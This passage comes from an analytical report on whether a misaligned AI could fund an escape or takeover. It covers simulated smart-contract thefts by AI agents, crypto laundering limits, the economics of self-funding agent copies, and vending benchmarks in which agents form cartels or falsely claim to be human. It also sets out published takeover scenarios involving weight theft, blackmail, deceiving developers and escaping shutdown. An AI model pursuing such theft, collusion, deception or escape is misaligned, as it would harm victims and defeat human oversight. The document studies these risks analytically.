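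In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS, tested ten AI models on 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together the models robbed 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. Because the models might have read about these thefts during training, the researchers also counted only the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. That left $4.6 million from 19 contracts, 92% of it from just two. The other 17 yielded an average of about $22,000 each (our calculation).

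Both totals come from contracts that somebody had already robbed. To test whether this kind of theft would be profitable on other contracts, Xiao and colleagues gave two models 2,849 recent ones with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, with a combined value of $3,694. Running the cheaper model on all the contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218, or $109 per theft.

The researchers had selected those contracts from 9.4 million on one blockchain, using criteria such as having at least $1,000 available to trade. If the rest had been equally lucrative, an AI could have made about $720,000 by searching all of them (our calculation). It would also have had competition. Four days after a model found one of the flaws, a real thief used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money from the other contract and returned it to its owners.

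Models have since improved. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports an updated test, run in May on 12 contracts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made a simulated total of $57.4 million across 200 past thefts. It cost $2.39 per case to run, or $478 in total, which works out to about $120,000 for each dollar spent. The earlier search for new flaws brought in $1.06 per dollar. The models were different, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of contracts. Huang and colleagues used only contracts that had already lost money, and told the agents what kind of flaw each one had and where it was.

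| Test | Contracts | Simulated money taken | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, all past thefts, ten models combined | 405 | $550.1 million | not comparable |
| Xiao and colleagues, thefts after training | 34 | $4.6 million | not comparable |
| Xiao and colleagues, no known flaws | 2,849 | $3,694 | $3,476 |
| Cheng and colleagues, thefts since January 2026 | 12 | $35 million | not comparable |
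| Huang and colleagues, past thefts with hints | 200 | $57.4 million | $478 |

The growth rates in these studies measure how much better each new model is at stealing from a fixed set of contracts. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount models could take doubled every 1.3 months over a year, and Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time at 0.7 months for more recent models. A sum of $35 million that doubled every 0.7 months would pass $1 billion in under three and a half months (arithmetic). But the rates don't show how fast stolen funds would grow, because nobody can steal the same contract's money twice, and Mythos Preview had already succeeded on every contract in its test.

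The total available is limited too. Huang and colleagues calculated that thieves made $1.1 billion from 539 real thefts between 2020 and 2026. The median theft was $49,000, and the largest, at $513 million, made up almost half the total. An AI that carried out all 539 would have collected, over six years, about as much as Anthropic's customers paid the company every eight days in May 2026 (arithmetic).

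Xiao and colleagues' simulations were generous in starting each agent with a million units of the blockchain's own currency. A million Ether would be worth over $2 billion at late-October 2026 prices. A real AI would have to find or borrow whatever working capital it needed. But the tests may understate what an AI could steal, because they cover only flaws in contract code. The largest thefts of 2026 came from exchanges and did not depend on such flaws.

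### The record theft

The largest theft on record happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October 2026. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reports that thieves moved assets worth about $6.36 billion in about 20 minutes. *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (The National, 2026) cites a slightly lower estimate of $5.9 billion from the analysis firm Chainalysis. Binance's own figure of $6.3 billion estimates the total impact and is not a confirmed amount stolen, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*.

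Chainalysis and another analysis firm, TRM Labs, both blamed human hackers from North Korea with high confidence. North Korean hackers also set the previous record in February 2025, when they took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit (Gerut, 2026, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*).

No other published figure in this debate involves so much money in so little time. Shulman's payback time implies that turning $30,000 into $1 billion would take 130 days, while these thieves stole six times as much in 20 minutes. That time excludes preparation, however, and nobody has said publicly how long that took. The thieves also belong to a state organisation with years of practice, and 20 months passed between their two record thefts.

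Thefts this large are too rare to count on as income. Crypto thieves took $3.4 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Chainalysis data cited by The National. The cryptocurrency industry's total losses over the 15 years from 2011 until the attack on Binance, including fraud, were about $26 billion to $27 billion, which is less than 3% of $1 trillion. A misaligned AI as skilled as the best human thieves might steal more than $1 billion in a day, but there is no precedent for stealing $1 trillion.

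### What thieves can spend

Binance's partners froze about $3 billion, nearly half the stolen money, within a day. Much of it was in stablecoins, tokens that their issuers promise to exchange for ordinary currency. The issuers can freeze their own tokens, and dpa-AFX's *Binance Hit By Record $6.3 Bln Crypto Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle over $800 million. That left the thieves with at most $3.3 billion.

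Other large thefts have also produced less than the headlines suggested:

| Theft | Reported size | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Companies froze about $3 billion within a day |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | The thieves had begun to launder about $160 million by the first weekend |
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | $570 million | The thief got away with about $115 million |
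| Poly Network, August 2021 | $610 million | The thieves returned nearly all of it |

The Bybit figure comes from Tribune Online. The figure for BNB Chain, a blockchain linked to Binance, comes from Matthews (2026), *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, and the Poly Network figure comes from *Binance hack 2026* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain why thieves can often keep cryptocurrency but find it harder to use. A bank can reverse or block a transfer between accounts, but normally nobody can do this on a blockchain. However, blockchain transfers are public, and the authorities have a chance to intervene when the holder exchanges the cryptocurrency for ordinary currency or goods. They stress that these controls have gaps, and worry that an AI with access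 to cryptocurrency would be harder to stop than one that needs a bank account.

The Bybit theft gives a rough idea of how long this stage takes. The attack was on a Friday, and the thieves had processed $160 million by the end of the weekend, or about $80 million a day. At that pace, $1.5 billion would take about 19 days and $3.3 billion about 41. Money that has entered this process isn't necessarily ready to spend, so the true delay could be much longer. Large sales also reduce the value of what the thieves have left. Ether fell by more than 3% after the Binance theft, although news of the theft probably caused most of the drop.

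An AI would also have to keep the money. Marino and Juels describe an AI agent that lost $100,000 in cryptocurrency to an attacker, and another that meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Nobody can reverse the transfers, so a single mistake could cost the AI everything it had stolen. In the growth equation, losses like these add to λ, the share of its wealth that an AI loses over time.

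If the Binance thieves could spend all $3.3 billion on hardware, they could buy about 42,000 GB300 GPUs in working order, for less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 cost (arithmetic). But they would need a seller who didn't ask where the money came from. Bribes would be a more practical use of the money. The same sum could pay 33,000 people $100,000 each, far more people than the scenario by Shah and colleagues requires.

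A theft on this scale also attracts immediate attention. Binance was working with the FBI and the Secret Service within a day, and two analysis firms were tracking the funds. An AI whose plan depends on appearing to work normally, as in Karnofsky's scenario, would risk exposing itself for a few billion dollars that it might not be able to spend for weeks.

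## A dated forecast of self-funding copies and what agents have earned

An AI that doesn't steal money or sell its weights has to earn enough to keep itself running. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this as a condition. They use "self-sovereign" for an AI system that pays for its own operation and doesn't depend on any person to keep it going. To get there, an agent must first control some money and take in at least as much as it spends:

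E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. Inference is the computing that produces the model's output. The next three costs are outside software and AI services, rented servers and storage, and payment fees. The last is what the agent spends on failed attempts.

An agent can meet this condition without making a profit. In the payback formula, w is its revenue per hour and c is its costs, so an agent that only just funds itself has w = c. It can keep running but can never afford a second copy. The condition also omits losses such as frozen accounts, and a physical business's spending on stock, rent and wages.

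Failed attempts can easily be the largest cost. If a freelance job paid $400 (an invented figure), an agent that completed one job in 40 would break even only if each attempt cost $10 or less, while one that completed a quarter of its jobs could spend up to $100 per attempt. Qu and colleagues point out that mistakes build up over long tasks because an agent works from its own earlier output. By our calculation, if any mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 37% of 100-step jobs, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes about 90%.

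They consider self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility", but they wrote in April 2026 that there was still little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. This is partly because few tests measure revenue and costs together. Costs also vary a lot. Some agent software uses tokens very heavily, while running MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, reportedly costs about $1 an hour in some configurations.

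### 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, published in May 2025, gives a dated scenario in which AIs fund themselves. It is an alternative to the AI 2027 scenario and branches off from it in mid-2026. Ånestrand uses "rogue AIs" to mean systems that copy themselves and operate without human oversight. In the scenario, the first wave appears when somebody releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download. There are about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, about a million in early 2027, after a stronger model leaks, and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

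In November, 70% of the rogue AIs exist to earn money. People deploy most of these with some starting funds and instructions to generate income. The AIs earn it by legal and illegal means, spend most of it on computing power, and send some to accounts belonging to the people who launched them. Another 20% carry out cyberwarfare, with initial funding from governments. The rest have miscellaneous or destructive goals.

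Many of these AIs are still following somebody's instructions, so they aren't misaligned. They also hold their money separately. If each of the 70,000 earners cleared $1 an hour, together they would make $613 million a year, but each would make only $8,760 (arithmetic). To pay for a takeover, they would have to pool their money, including the part people expected to receive.

Ånestrand describes the growth as exponential, so the growth formula can be used to estimate how profitable the copies would have to be. If people launched 1,000 copies and reinvestment produced the rest over five months, that hundredfold increase in 150 days would require a payback time of 33 days. If each copy needed its own $30,000 H100, the chip in Shulman's example, it would have to make a profit of about $38 an hour. If the copies reinvested only 80% of their profit and lost 1% of their holdings a day, the payback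 time would have to be 20 days and the profit $63 an hour. If people launched 10,000 copies instead, $19 an hour would be enough with full reinvestment and no losses. These payback times and hourly profits are calculated from the formula.

Growth is easier still if the copies rent their hardware. A copy that spends all its money on rent every month, and is paid at the end of the month, must earn 2.5 times its rent to grow a hundredfold in five months. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that is $7.50 an hour, which is low compared with the wages in the other estimates. The forecast requires tens of thousands of AIs to earn well over twice what they cost, but they don't have to be able to do a skilled professional's job.

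In the scenario, growth slows as hardware becomes harder to get. In what appears to be his own comment under *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* on LessWrong, the author writes that he first expected larger effects but concluded that copies of the leaked model would be too large for the population to exceed "a few million instances at most". That limit is reasonable, because three million copies with one H100 each would use almost a fifth of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimated was running at the end of 2025 (arithmetic).

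### What happened by November

Nobody counts rogue AIs, so the November figure is hard to check directly. A company that rents out GPUs sees only a customer, a workload and a payment. An AI with a human sponsor could look like any other small business, and one that shared a cheap model with thousands of ordinary users would be even harder to notice.

But the AIs in the scenario are widely noticed. By November 2026, governments around the world have hurriedly set up teams to find and disable them, and the public has briefly panicked. There was apparently no public sign of such a campaign by the middle of that month, so the forecast as Ånestrand wrote it seems to have been wrong, at least about the date. A population of a few hundred or a few thousand AIs is much harder to rule out.

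The cost of hardware may be one reason. The LessWrong post *the next ecology* puts the price of a cluster that can run a frontier model at roughly a million dollars and concludes that escape isn't yet practical for such a model. An AI that wanted its own hardware would need the full million before it could run even one copy, even if the cluster could serve many. It could use a smaller model that runs on cheaper hardware, but that model would probably earn less.

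The other likely reason is that agents were not yet good enough at making money. Several companies and newspapers have let AI agents run real or simulated businesses, and the results are the most direct evidence of what a copy can earn.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents as business managers, built the benchmark *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. If it can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. The agent looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the test is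 meant to measure whether an agent stays reliable over a very long task.

The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, so the best score almost doubled within the year. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, both score over $8,000, about as much as the leader in February. If managing a simple business is the test, an open model of roughly the kind that starts Ånestrand's first wave may already exist.

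GPT-6 Astra's money grew 31-fold in a year, which works out to a doubling every 74 days at a constant growth rate. Extending that curve would be a mistake, because the agent has one machine in one location and a second $15,000 would not let it sell twice as many drinks. Its average gain was $41 a day, or $1.71 an hour. Andon Labs finds that the scores of successive leading models have risen linearly, by about $822 a month.

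The hourly figure could also be too low. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or between eight and 16 for each simulated day, so the agent is idle for most of the simulated year. A copy with access to more machines could presumably run dozens of them in the same time. But running the model costs real money, while the profit is only simulated. A model produces 60 to 100 million tokens during a run. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million, that would cost $1,500 to $2,500, plus the cost of everything the model reads.

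Some of the profits would also be illegal. Andon Labs has a version of the test in which several agents compete at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent its competitors there to expensive suppliers and organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. A misaligned AI might not mind breaking the law, but a business that depends on cartels is easier for the authorities to close.

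### Real shops

Agents have done much worse with real customers. The first trial was Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a vending operation at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claude sold engraved tungsten cubes, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let Anthropic's employees talk it into steep discounts. It lost money at first. A second phase went better, but the company introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional roles at the same time (IntuitionLabs, *Andon Labs' Project Vend*, 2026), so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

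The Wall Street Journal tried something similar in December 2025, with one agent running a kiosk in its offices and another acting as chief executive. The agents started with $1,000. Their purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was soon ruined, according to Futurism.

In August 2025, these agents controlled seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company's staff could place orders and restock the machines when an agent asked, and charged the agent a fee. The agents' accounts therefore include at least some of the cost of the labour they can't do themselves.

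Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a payment card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna chooses the products, sets the prices and manages the staff, at first two people and later three. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had a little over $60,000 of its budget left and had taken in about $20,000. Anthropic's bill for running Luna was also about $20,000.

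The shop's true loss is probably larger than the missing $40,000. If it began with $100,000, took in $20,000 and has $60,000 left, it has spent about $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI bill ($20,000) account for $57,500 of that. The remaining $2,500 could not cover all the stock and the wages of two or three people in San Francisco, so Andon Labs must be paying for something separately. If it pays the AI bill, the total loss is about $60,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says Luna is "down $62,000", though this may be a slip for "down to $62,000".

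Some of Luna's mistakes were basic. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things, and thought the shop couldn't run without people. etailment reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Luna's financial results therefore depended on human staff and supervision, and it would presumably have lost more without them.

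A Stockholm café run by an AI agent called Mona has had similar results. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that, as of 12 November 2026, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. If the average sale were $8, a figure invented for illustration, ten sales a day would bring in $3.33 an hour over 24 hours, before subtracting the cost of coffee.

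### Work that needs no shop

An AI that wanted to make money would more likely sell work it could deliver online than run a shop, which is a poor business for a program. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on freelance projects of this kind, such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite its 2.5% success rate, which is the one-in-40 rate in the earlier example. Success means that the agent completes the whole project to a professional standard.

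A real agent could not try 40 times, because each failure would leave a dissatisfied client, and after a few it would find little work at any price. But the figure dates from October 2025, and models have improved considerably since then. It also comes from unusually demanding projects. The same agents do better at narrower tasks such as writing code, though competition from other AIs is strongest there.

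Qu and colleagues mention one case of an agent earning money online. It wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or ten cents a post, from a platform that pays for content. The $200 is revenue, before subtracting the cost of the model. They also list several projects in which agents trade shares or cryptocurrency, but give no profits for them. Trading profits would need careful interpretation, because an agent can make money for a month by luck or because the whole market rose.

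### Nineteen cents an hour

None of the real businesses with published accounts has made a profit, so the payback formula can't be applied to them, because a copy that loses money never pays for its hardware. Only the blog-writing agent might have made a profit. If it worked all week at a running cost of $1 an hour, the figure for MiniMax M2.5, it spent $168 to earn $200, a profit of $32, or 19 cents an hour. The revenue and the cost come from different systems, so this is an illustration of a good result, not a measurement.

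The table compares these figures with the ones that the forecasts require. Except for the assumed $100, all the hourly amounts are arithmetic.

| Case | Kind of money | Income per hour | Income per dollar spent on running the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated | $1.71 | Not comparable |
| Blog-writing agent | Real | $1.19 | $1.19, if it costs $1 an hour |
| Luna's shop, before stock, rent and wages | Real | About $5.50 | About $1 |
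| Ånestrand's rogue AIs, renting by the month | Forecast | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| Shulman's human-level worker, renting an H100 | Assumed | $100 | $33 |

Shulman's worker earns 84 times as much per hour as the blog-writing agent, and the difference in payback time is even larger. If the blog-writing agent had a $30,000 H100 to itself and paid 50 cents an hour for electricity, it would clear 69 cents an hour. Ignoring depreciation, it would need five years to recover the price of the chip, compared with 12.5 days for Shulman's worker. With depreciation, it would never recover the price, because it would earn only 20% of it a year, while *GATE* estimates that hardware loses 30% of its value a year.

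If the agent kept paying $1 an hour for a shared model, it would turn $168 into $200 every week, a return of 19%. Reinvesting all of it would double the money every four weeks, so the total would grow from one agent's budget to $1 billion in about 90 weeks. That is slower than the four to six months implied by Shulman's figures, but much faster than decades. Growth would be fast despite the thin margin because the agent would recoup its spending each week and have no hardware to buy.

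By then, however, six million agents would be publishing 12 billion blog posts a week, more than one for every person alive. Payments per post would have collapsed long before, because readers' time is limited and advertisers pay for readers. A fall from ten cents a post to eight would make the agents lose money. So a small online business might multiply its money quickly at first, but the size of its market would determine how rich it got.

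### Stronger models

These experiments measured models available in 2025 and 2026, in businesses researchers chose. Andon Labs says it opened the shop to learn what agents can and can't handle, and it did not pick the most profitable business it could think of. A person with no retail experience might also have lost money running a San Francisco boutique renting for $7,500 a month, and nobody ran a second shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna's losses are therefore better evidence about its reliability as a manager than about the most an agent could earn.

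The shop would still have lost around $40,000 if Luna had cost nothing to run, assuming that Andon Labs pays the AI bill separately. Better judgement might have helped more than a cheaper model, since overpricing and unplanned closures both reduce sales. In online work, by contrast, the AI is most of the cost. If the blog-writing agent's running cost fell from $1 an hour to 50 cents, its hourly profit would rise from 19 cents to 69 cents, as long as its competitors didn't use the same saving to cut their prices.

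Poor results today don't imply slow growth later, because growth depends on a margin that is now close to zero. An agent that earns 90 cents for every dollar it spends goes broke, while one that earns $2.50 fits the growth rate in Ånestrand's forecast. The leading model's score on Vending-Bench 2 almost doubled within a year, and an improvement of that size in real online work could take an agent most of the way from 90 cents to $2.50. But the benchmark's simulated customers accept whoever is running the vending machine. Outside the simulation, a better model would still have to persuade customers to hire it and platforms to pay it.

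Anthropic's revenue suggests that much of an AI's difficulty in making money lies in choosing the work and checking it. The family of models that couldn't make a profit selling candles and greeting cards was bringing in over $47 billion a year for Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic's customers choose the tasks, check the results and take responsibility for mistakes, and they pay for the tokens whether or not the work is useful. An AI selling finished work on its own account would have to choose and check the work itself and absorb the cost of every failure. Etailment reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. A misaligned AI might therefore earn more than Luna did with the same abilities by treating its staff and customers worse.

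## How dated takeover scenarios account for money

Several writers have described an AI takeover in story form, often with a timetable. The AI needs computers to run on, and usually laboratories, factories or human helpers as well, so the writer has to decide how it gets them. Very few of these writers have the AI earn the money to pay for them.

### From a week to three years

The oldest and fastest of these scenarios appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A superintelligence emails orders to commercial laboratories, then gets one person to finish the work through payment, blackmail or deception. It uses the resulting primitive molecular machine to build better ones. Yudkowsky imagined that the process might take about a week from the AI's key scientific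 discovery. He named no sum, but a few laboratory orders and one person's fee would presumably cost far less than $1 million.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a longer sequence of events and gives no dates. His AI improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts in the open. While it prepares, it might earn money, legally or otherwise, and spend it on computing power and services. It might also hack into machines or persuade people to work for it. Bostrom lists economic productivity as one of six "superpowers" an AI could have, along with others such as hacking and strategy, so money is only one of several ways to get what it needs.

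Shulman described two kinds of takeover in the second half of the interview that contains his payback figures, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In one, AIs secretly subvert the servers they run on. People continue to supply them with hardware and eventually build a largely automated army, which then ignores its orders. In the other, AIs act before they have robots, perhaps because they expect newer AIs to replace them. They have to rely on methods that take more knowledge than equipment, such as cyberattacks, threats with weapons of mass destruction and bargains with governments. They might also steal money and hire people with it.

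Patel objected that somebody has to open a bank account in person. Shulman replied that AIs could hire people electronically for quiet, illegal tasks, but that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not pay for an army on the scale of a nation's. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on its armed forces, so $30 billion would cover less than two weeks of that spending.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published the story *How AI takeover might happen in 2 years* in February 2025. The two years start then, so they include the time it takes to develop the AI. The AI gains control of its developer's computers from the inside and then weakens humanity through war and disease. It makes its plans on hardware the developer has already paid for.

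In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops a misaligned AI, Agent-4, in September 2027. By December, Agent-4's successor has so much influence that people have probably lost their last chance to stop it. But the AIs don't kill most of humanity until mid-2030.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a new story about Sable, an AI developed by a company called Galvanic. In a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable thinks for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic soon releases Sable to corporate customers, and Sable steals its own weights, then gets the use of 2,000 GPUs through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity.

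| Story | How long it takes | Amount named | Source of the resources | Would it fail if the AI had no money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | About a week | None | Laboratories and one human helper | Perhaps, but it needs only a small sum |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No dates | None | Business, crime, hacked machines, persuaded people | No |
| Shulman, AIs that wait | No dates, though the army might take only months to build | None | The developer's servers, then whatever people build | No |
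| Shulman, AIs that act early | No dates | Tens of billions of dollars, as too little for an army | Theft, threats and bargains | Probably not |
| Clymer, 2025 | Two years, including the AI's development | None that the plot depends on | The developer's hardware | No |
| AI 2027 | Three months until people lose control, nearly three years until mid-2030 | "Trillions" from investors | The developer's hardware, investors and governments | No, but other people have to pay |
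| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Days until Sable reaches customers, longer for the rest | 2,000 GPUs | Theft, fraud, blackmail or diverted capacity | Not if it can divert enough hardware |

### Trillions for Agent-5

When Agent-4 appears, OpenBrain is already running 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design the next model as long as it seems trustworthy.

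Staying also saves Agent-4 a great deal of money. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's computing hardware costs $200 billion to own in 2026, and by June 2027 the company is using 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of an earlier model. That share of the 2026 hardware would cost $12 billion. An AI that started with one $30,000 GPU would need more than five months to buy that much, even with Shulman's payback time of 12.5 days and no shortage of customers or chips (arithmetic). Agent-4 can use comparable hardware from its first day.

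OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 is $35 billion and its computing costs are $40 billion, so investors help pay for the hardware before the misaligned AI exists.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 gains power through office politics. Its developer, OpenBrain, finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals. Agent-5 advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and trades favours among them. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Like a typical lobbyist, though, Agent-5 works for a company with money. One of its arguments for more autonomy is that it could quickly develop very profitable products for OpenBrain.

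The trillions come in 2028, when the United States and China set up special zones for AI-managed factories and Wall Street invests in them. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. At $50,000 each, the price Shulman used, twelve million robots a year would cost $600 billion, not counting the factories (arithmetic), so "trillions" is about right for what the zones build.

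The schedule is less plausible than the budget. The robot industry makes a few hundred thousand robots a year, so production would have to grow roughly 30-fold, mostly in 2028. Raw materials may not be the obstacle, since Shulman estimates that carmakers could turn their present output into a billion robots, and twelve million is only 1.2% of that. But someone would still have to convert the factories and make enough motors, sensors and chips. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, like Shulman, expect AI managers to convert industry faster than people did in the Second World War.

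By this time, Agent-5 is planning how to spend the money, and the officials who could overrule it almost always accept its recommendations. The investors' trillions are therefore close to controlled funds, since people spend them as the AI asks. But Agent-5 gets this money after people have lost control, so the money can't have caused that loss. It pays for the robots that later make people unnecessary.

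The takeover in *AI 2027* is fast or slow depending on when it counts as complete. Agent-4 and its successor need about three months to become practically impossible to stop. *AI 2027* says that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than it describes, which would change those three months to anywhere from under three weeks to 15 months (this report's calculation). None of this time depends on how fast an AI can earn money.

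### 2,000 GPUs for Sable

Sable also begins on hardware owned by its developer, Galvanic. It runs on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours, or 3.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $9.6 million to rent at $3 per GPU-hour (arithmetic). Galvanic pays for this without knowing what Sable is thinking about.

Unlike Agent-4, Sable seeks hardware that its developer can't switch off. It obtains 2,000 GPUs, only 1% of the number it used at Galvanic. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost $60 million, while renting them at $3 an hour each would cost $4.3 million a month (arithmetic). In Xiao and colleagues' simulations, AI models took $4.6 million from recently robbed smart contracts. An AI competent at theft could therefore pay the first month's rent, if it could exchange what it stole for computing without anyone freezing the money.

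Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario doesn't depend on a single theft, because the AI, Sable, could also get the GPUs it needs by blackmailing someone or diverting computing capacity that belongs to others. This makes the scenario more robust but also harder to check, since showing that one method would fail wouldn't count against it.

The later stages require much more than 2,000 GPUs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to them in his blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He can't shake the feeling that there must be "practical bottlenecks" between an AI that has copied itself across the internet and one that builds robot factories and releases self-replicating nanotechnology. One commenter went further, writing that every AI apocalypse scenario he had seen depended on technology too advanced for anyone to model.

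That criticism fits Yudkowsky's 2008 story well, since its AI needs almost nothing once the molecular machine works. It fits AI 2027 less well. The weapons and robots in AI 2027 are far beyond today's, but people lose control before the AIs have built any of them. The robot economy also doubles about once a year, which is close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy without new technology.

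### Whether earning makes a takeover slower

If earning money is slow, takeovers should be fastest when the AI needs little money, uses its developer's hardware or steals what it lacks. The scenarios with timetables fit this pattern. Yudkowsky's AI finishes in a week on a small budget, Agent-4 becomes unstoppable in three months on OpenBrain's computers, and Sable acquires hardware through crime.

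No AI in the table gets rich by selling its work, so we can't conclude that earning a fortune that way would take a year or more. Bostrom allows for an AI doing this but doesn't say how long it would take. Karnofsky describes escaped copies that fund themselves, but he doesn't give dates either. Ånestrand's rogue AIs support a population of about 100,000 within months, but their money is spread over tens of thousands of separate operations.

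The story that opens Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) is one clear counterexample. An AI called Prometheus does small online tasks for pay, and its makers spend the income on renting more computers. Their money doubles every eight hours. At that rate it grows about a thousandfold in 80 hours (ten doublings), so earning produces a fortune within days.

The growth soon stops, however, because the makers find that they can't earn more than about $1 million a day from these tasks without attracting attention. That works out to almost three years to reach $1 billion, so they have Prometheus start a media business instead. Prometheus also works for its makers, who own the money and plan the takeover themselves. Tegmark could make earnings grow as fast as the plot required, but he limits them by the size of the market.

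A takeover can be slow for reasons other than the AI's need to accumulate money. In AI 2027, the AIs take until 2030 partly because factories take time to build and partly because waiting improves their chances. Shulman gives AIs a similar reason to wait, since people will build the hardware for them if nobody notices what has happened. In either scenario, an AI with unlimited money could still prefer the same schedule.

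### Conquest with very few resources

In comments on Xu and Shulman's post, Kokotajlo mentioned three sixteenth-century conquerors, a comparison he had set out in detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He was arguing against what he later called a simplistic model of military takeover. He thinks a small force with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can sometimes conquer a large region if its technology and its strategic and diplomatic skills are somewhat better than its opponents'.

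Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage, lost many men when the capital rebelled, and then organised an uprising among cities that resented Aztec rule. At the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish were about 1% of his army. The Spanish later betrayed their allies and ruled the whole region.

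Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at their first meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against opponents who had more cannons.

Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the rest is explained by skill in planning and diplomacy, which the conquerors had acquired in earlier campaigns. An AI might get a similar advantage from intelligence instead of experience, and use it to help one group defeat another until it ruled both.

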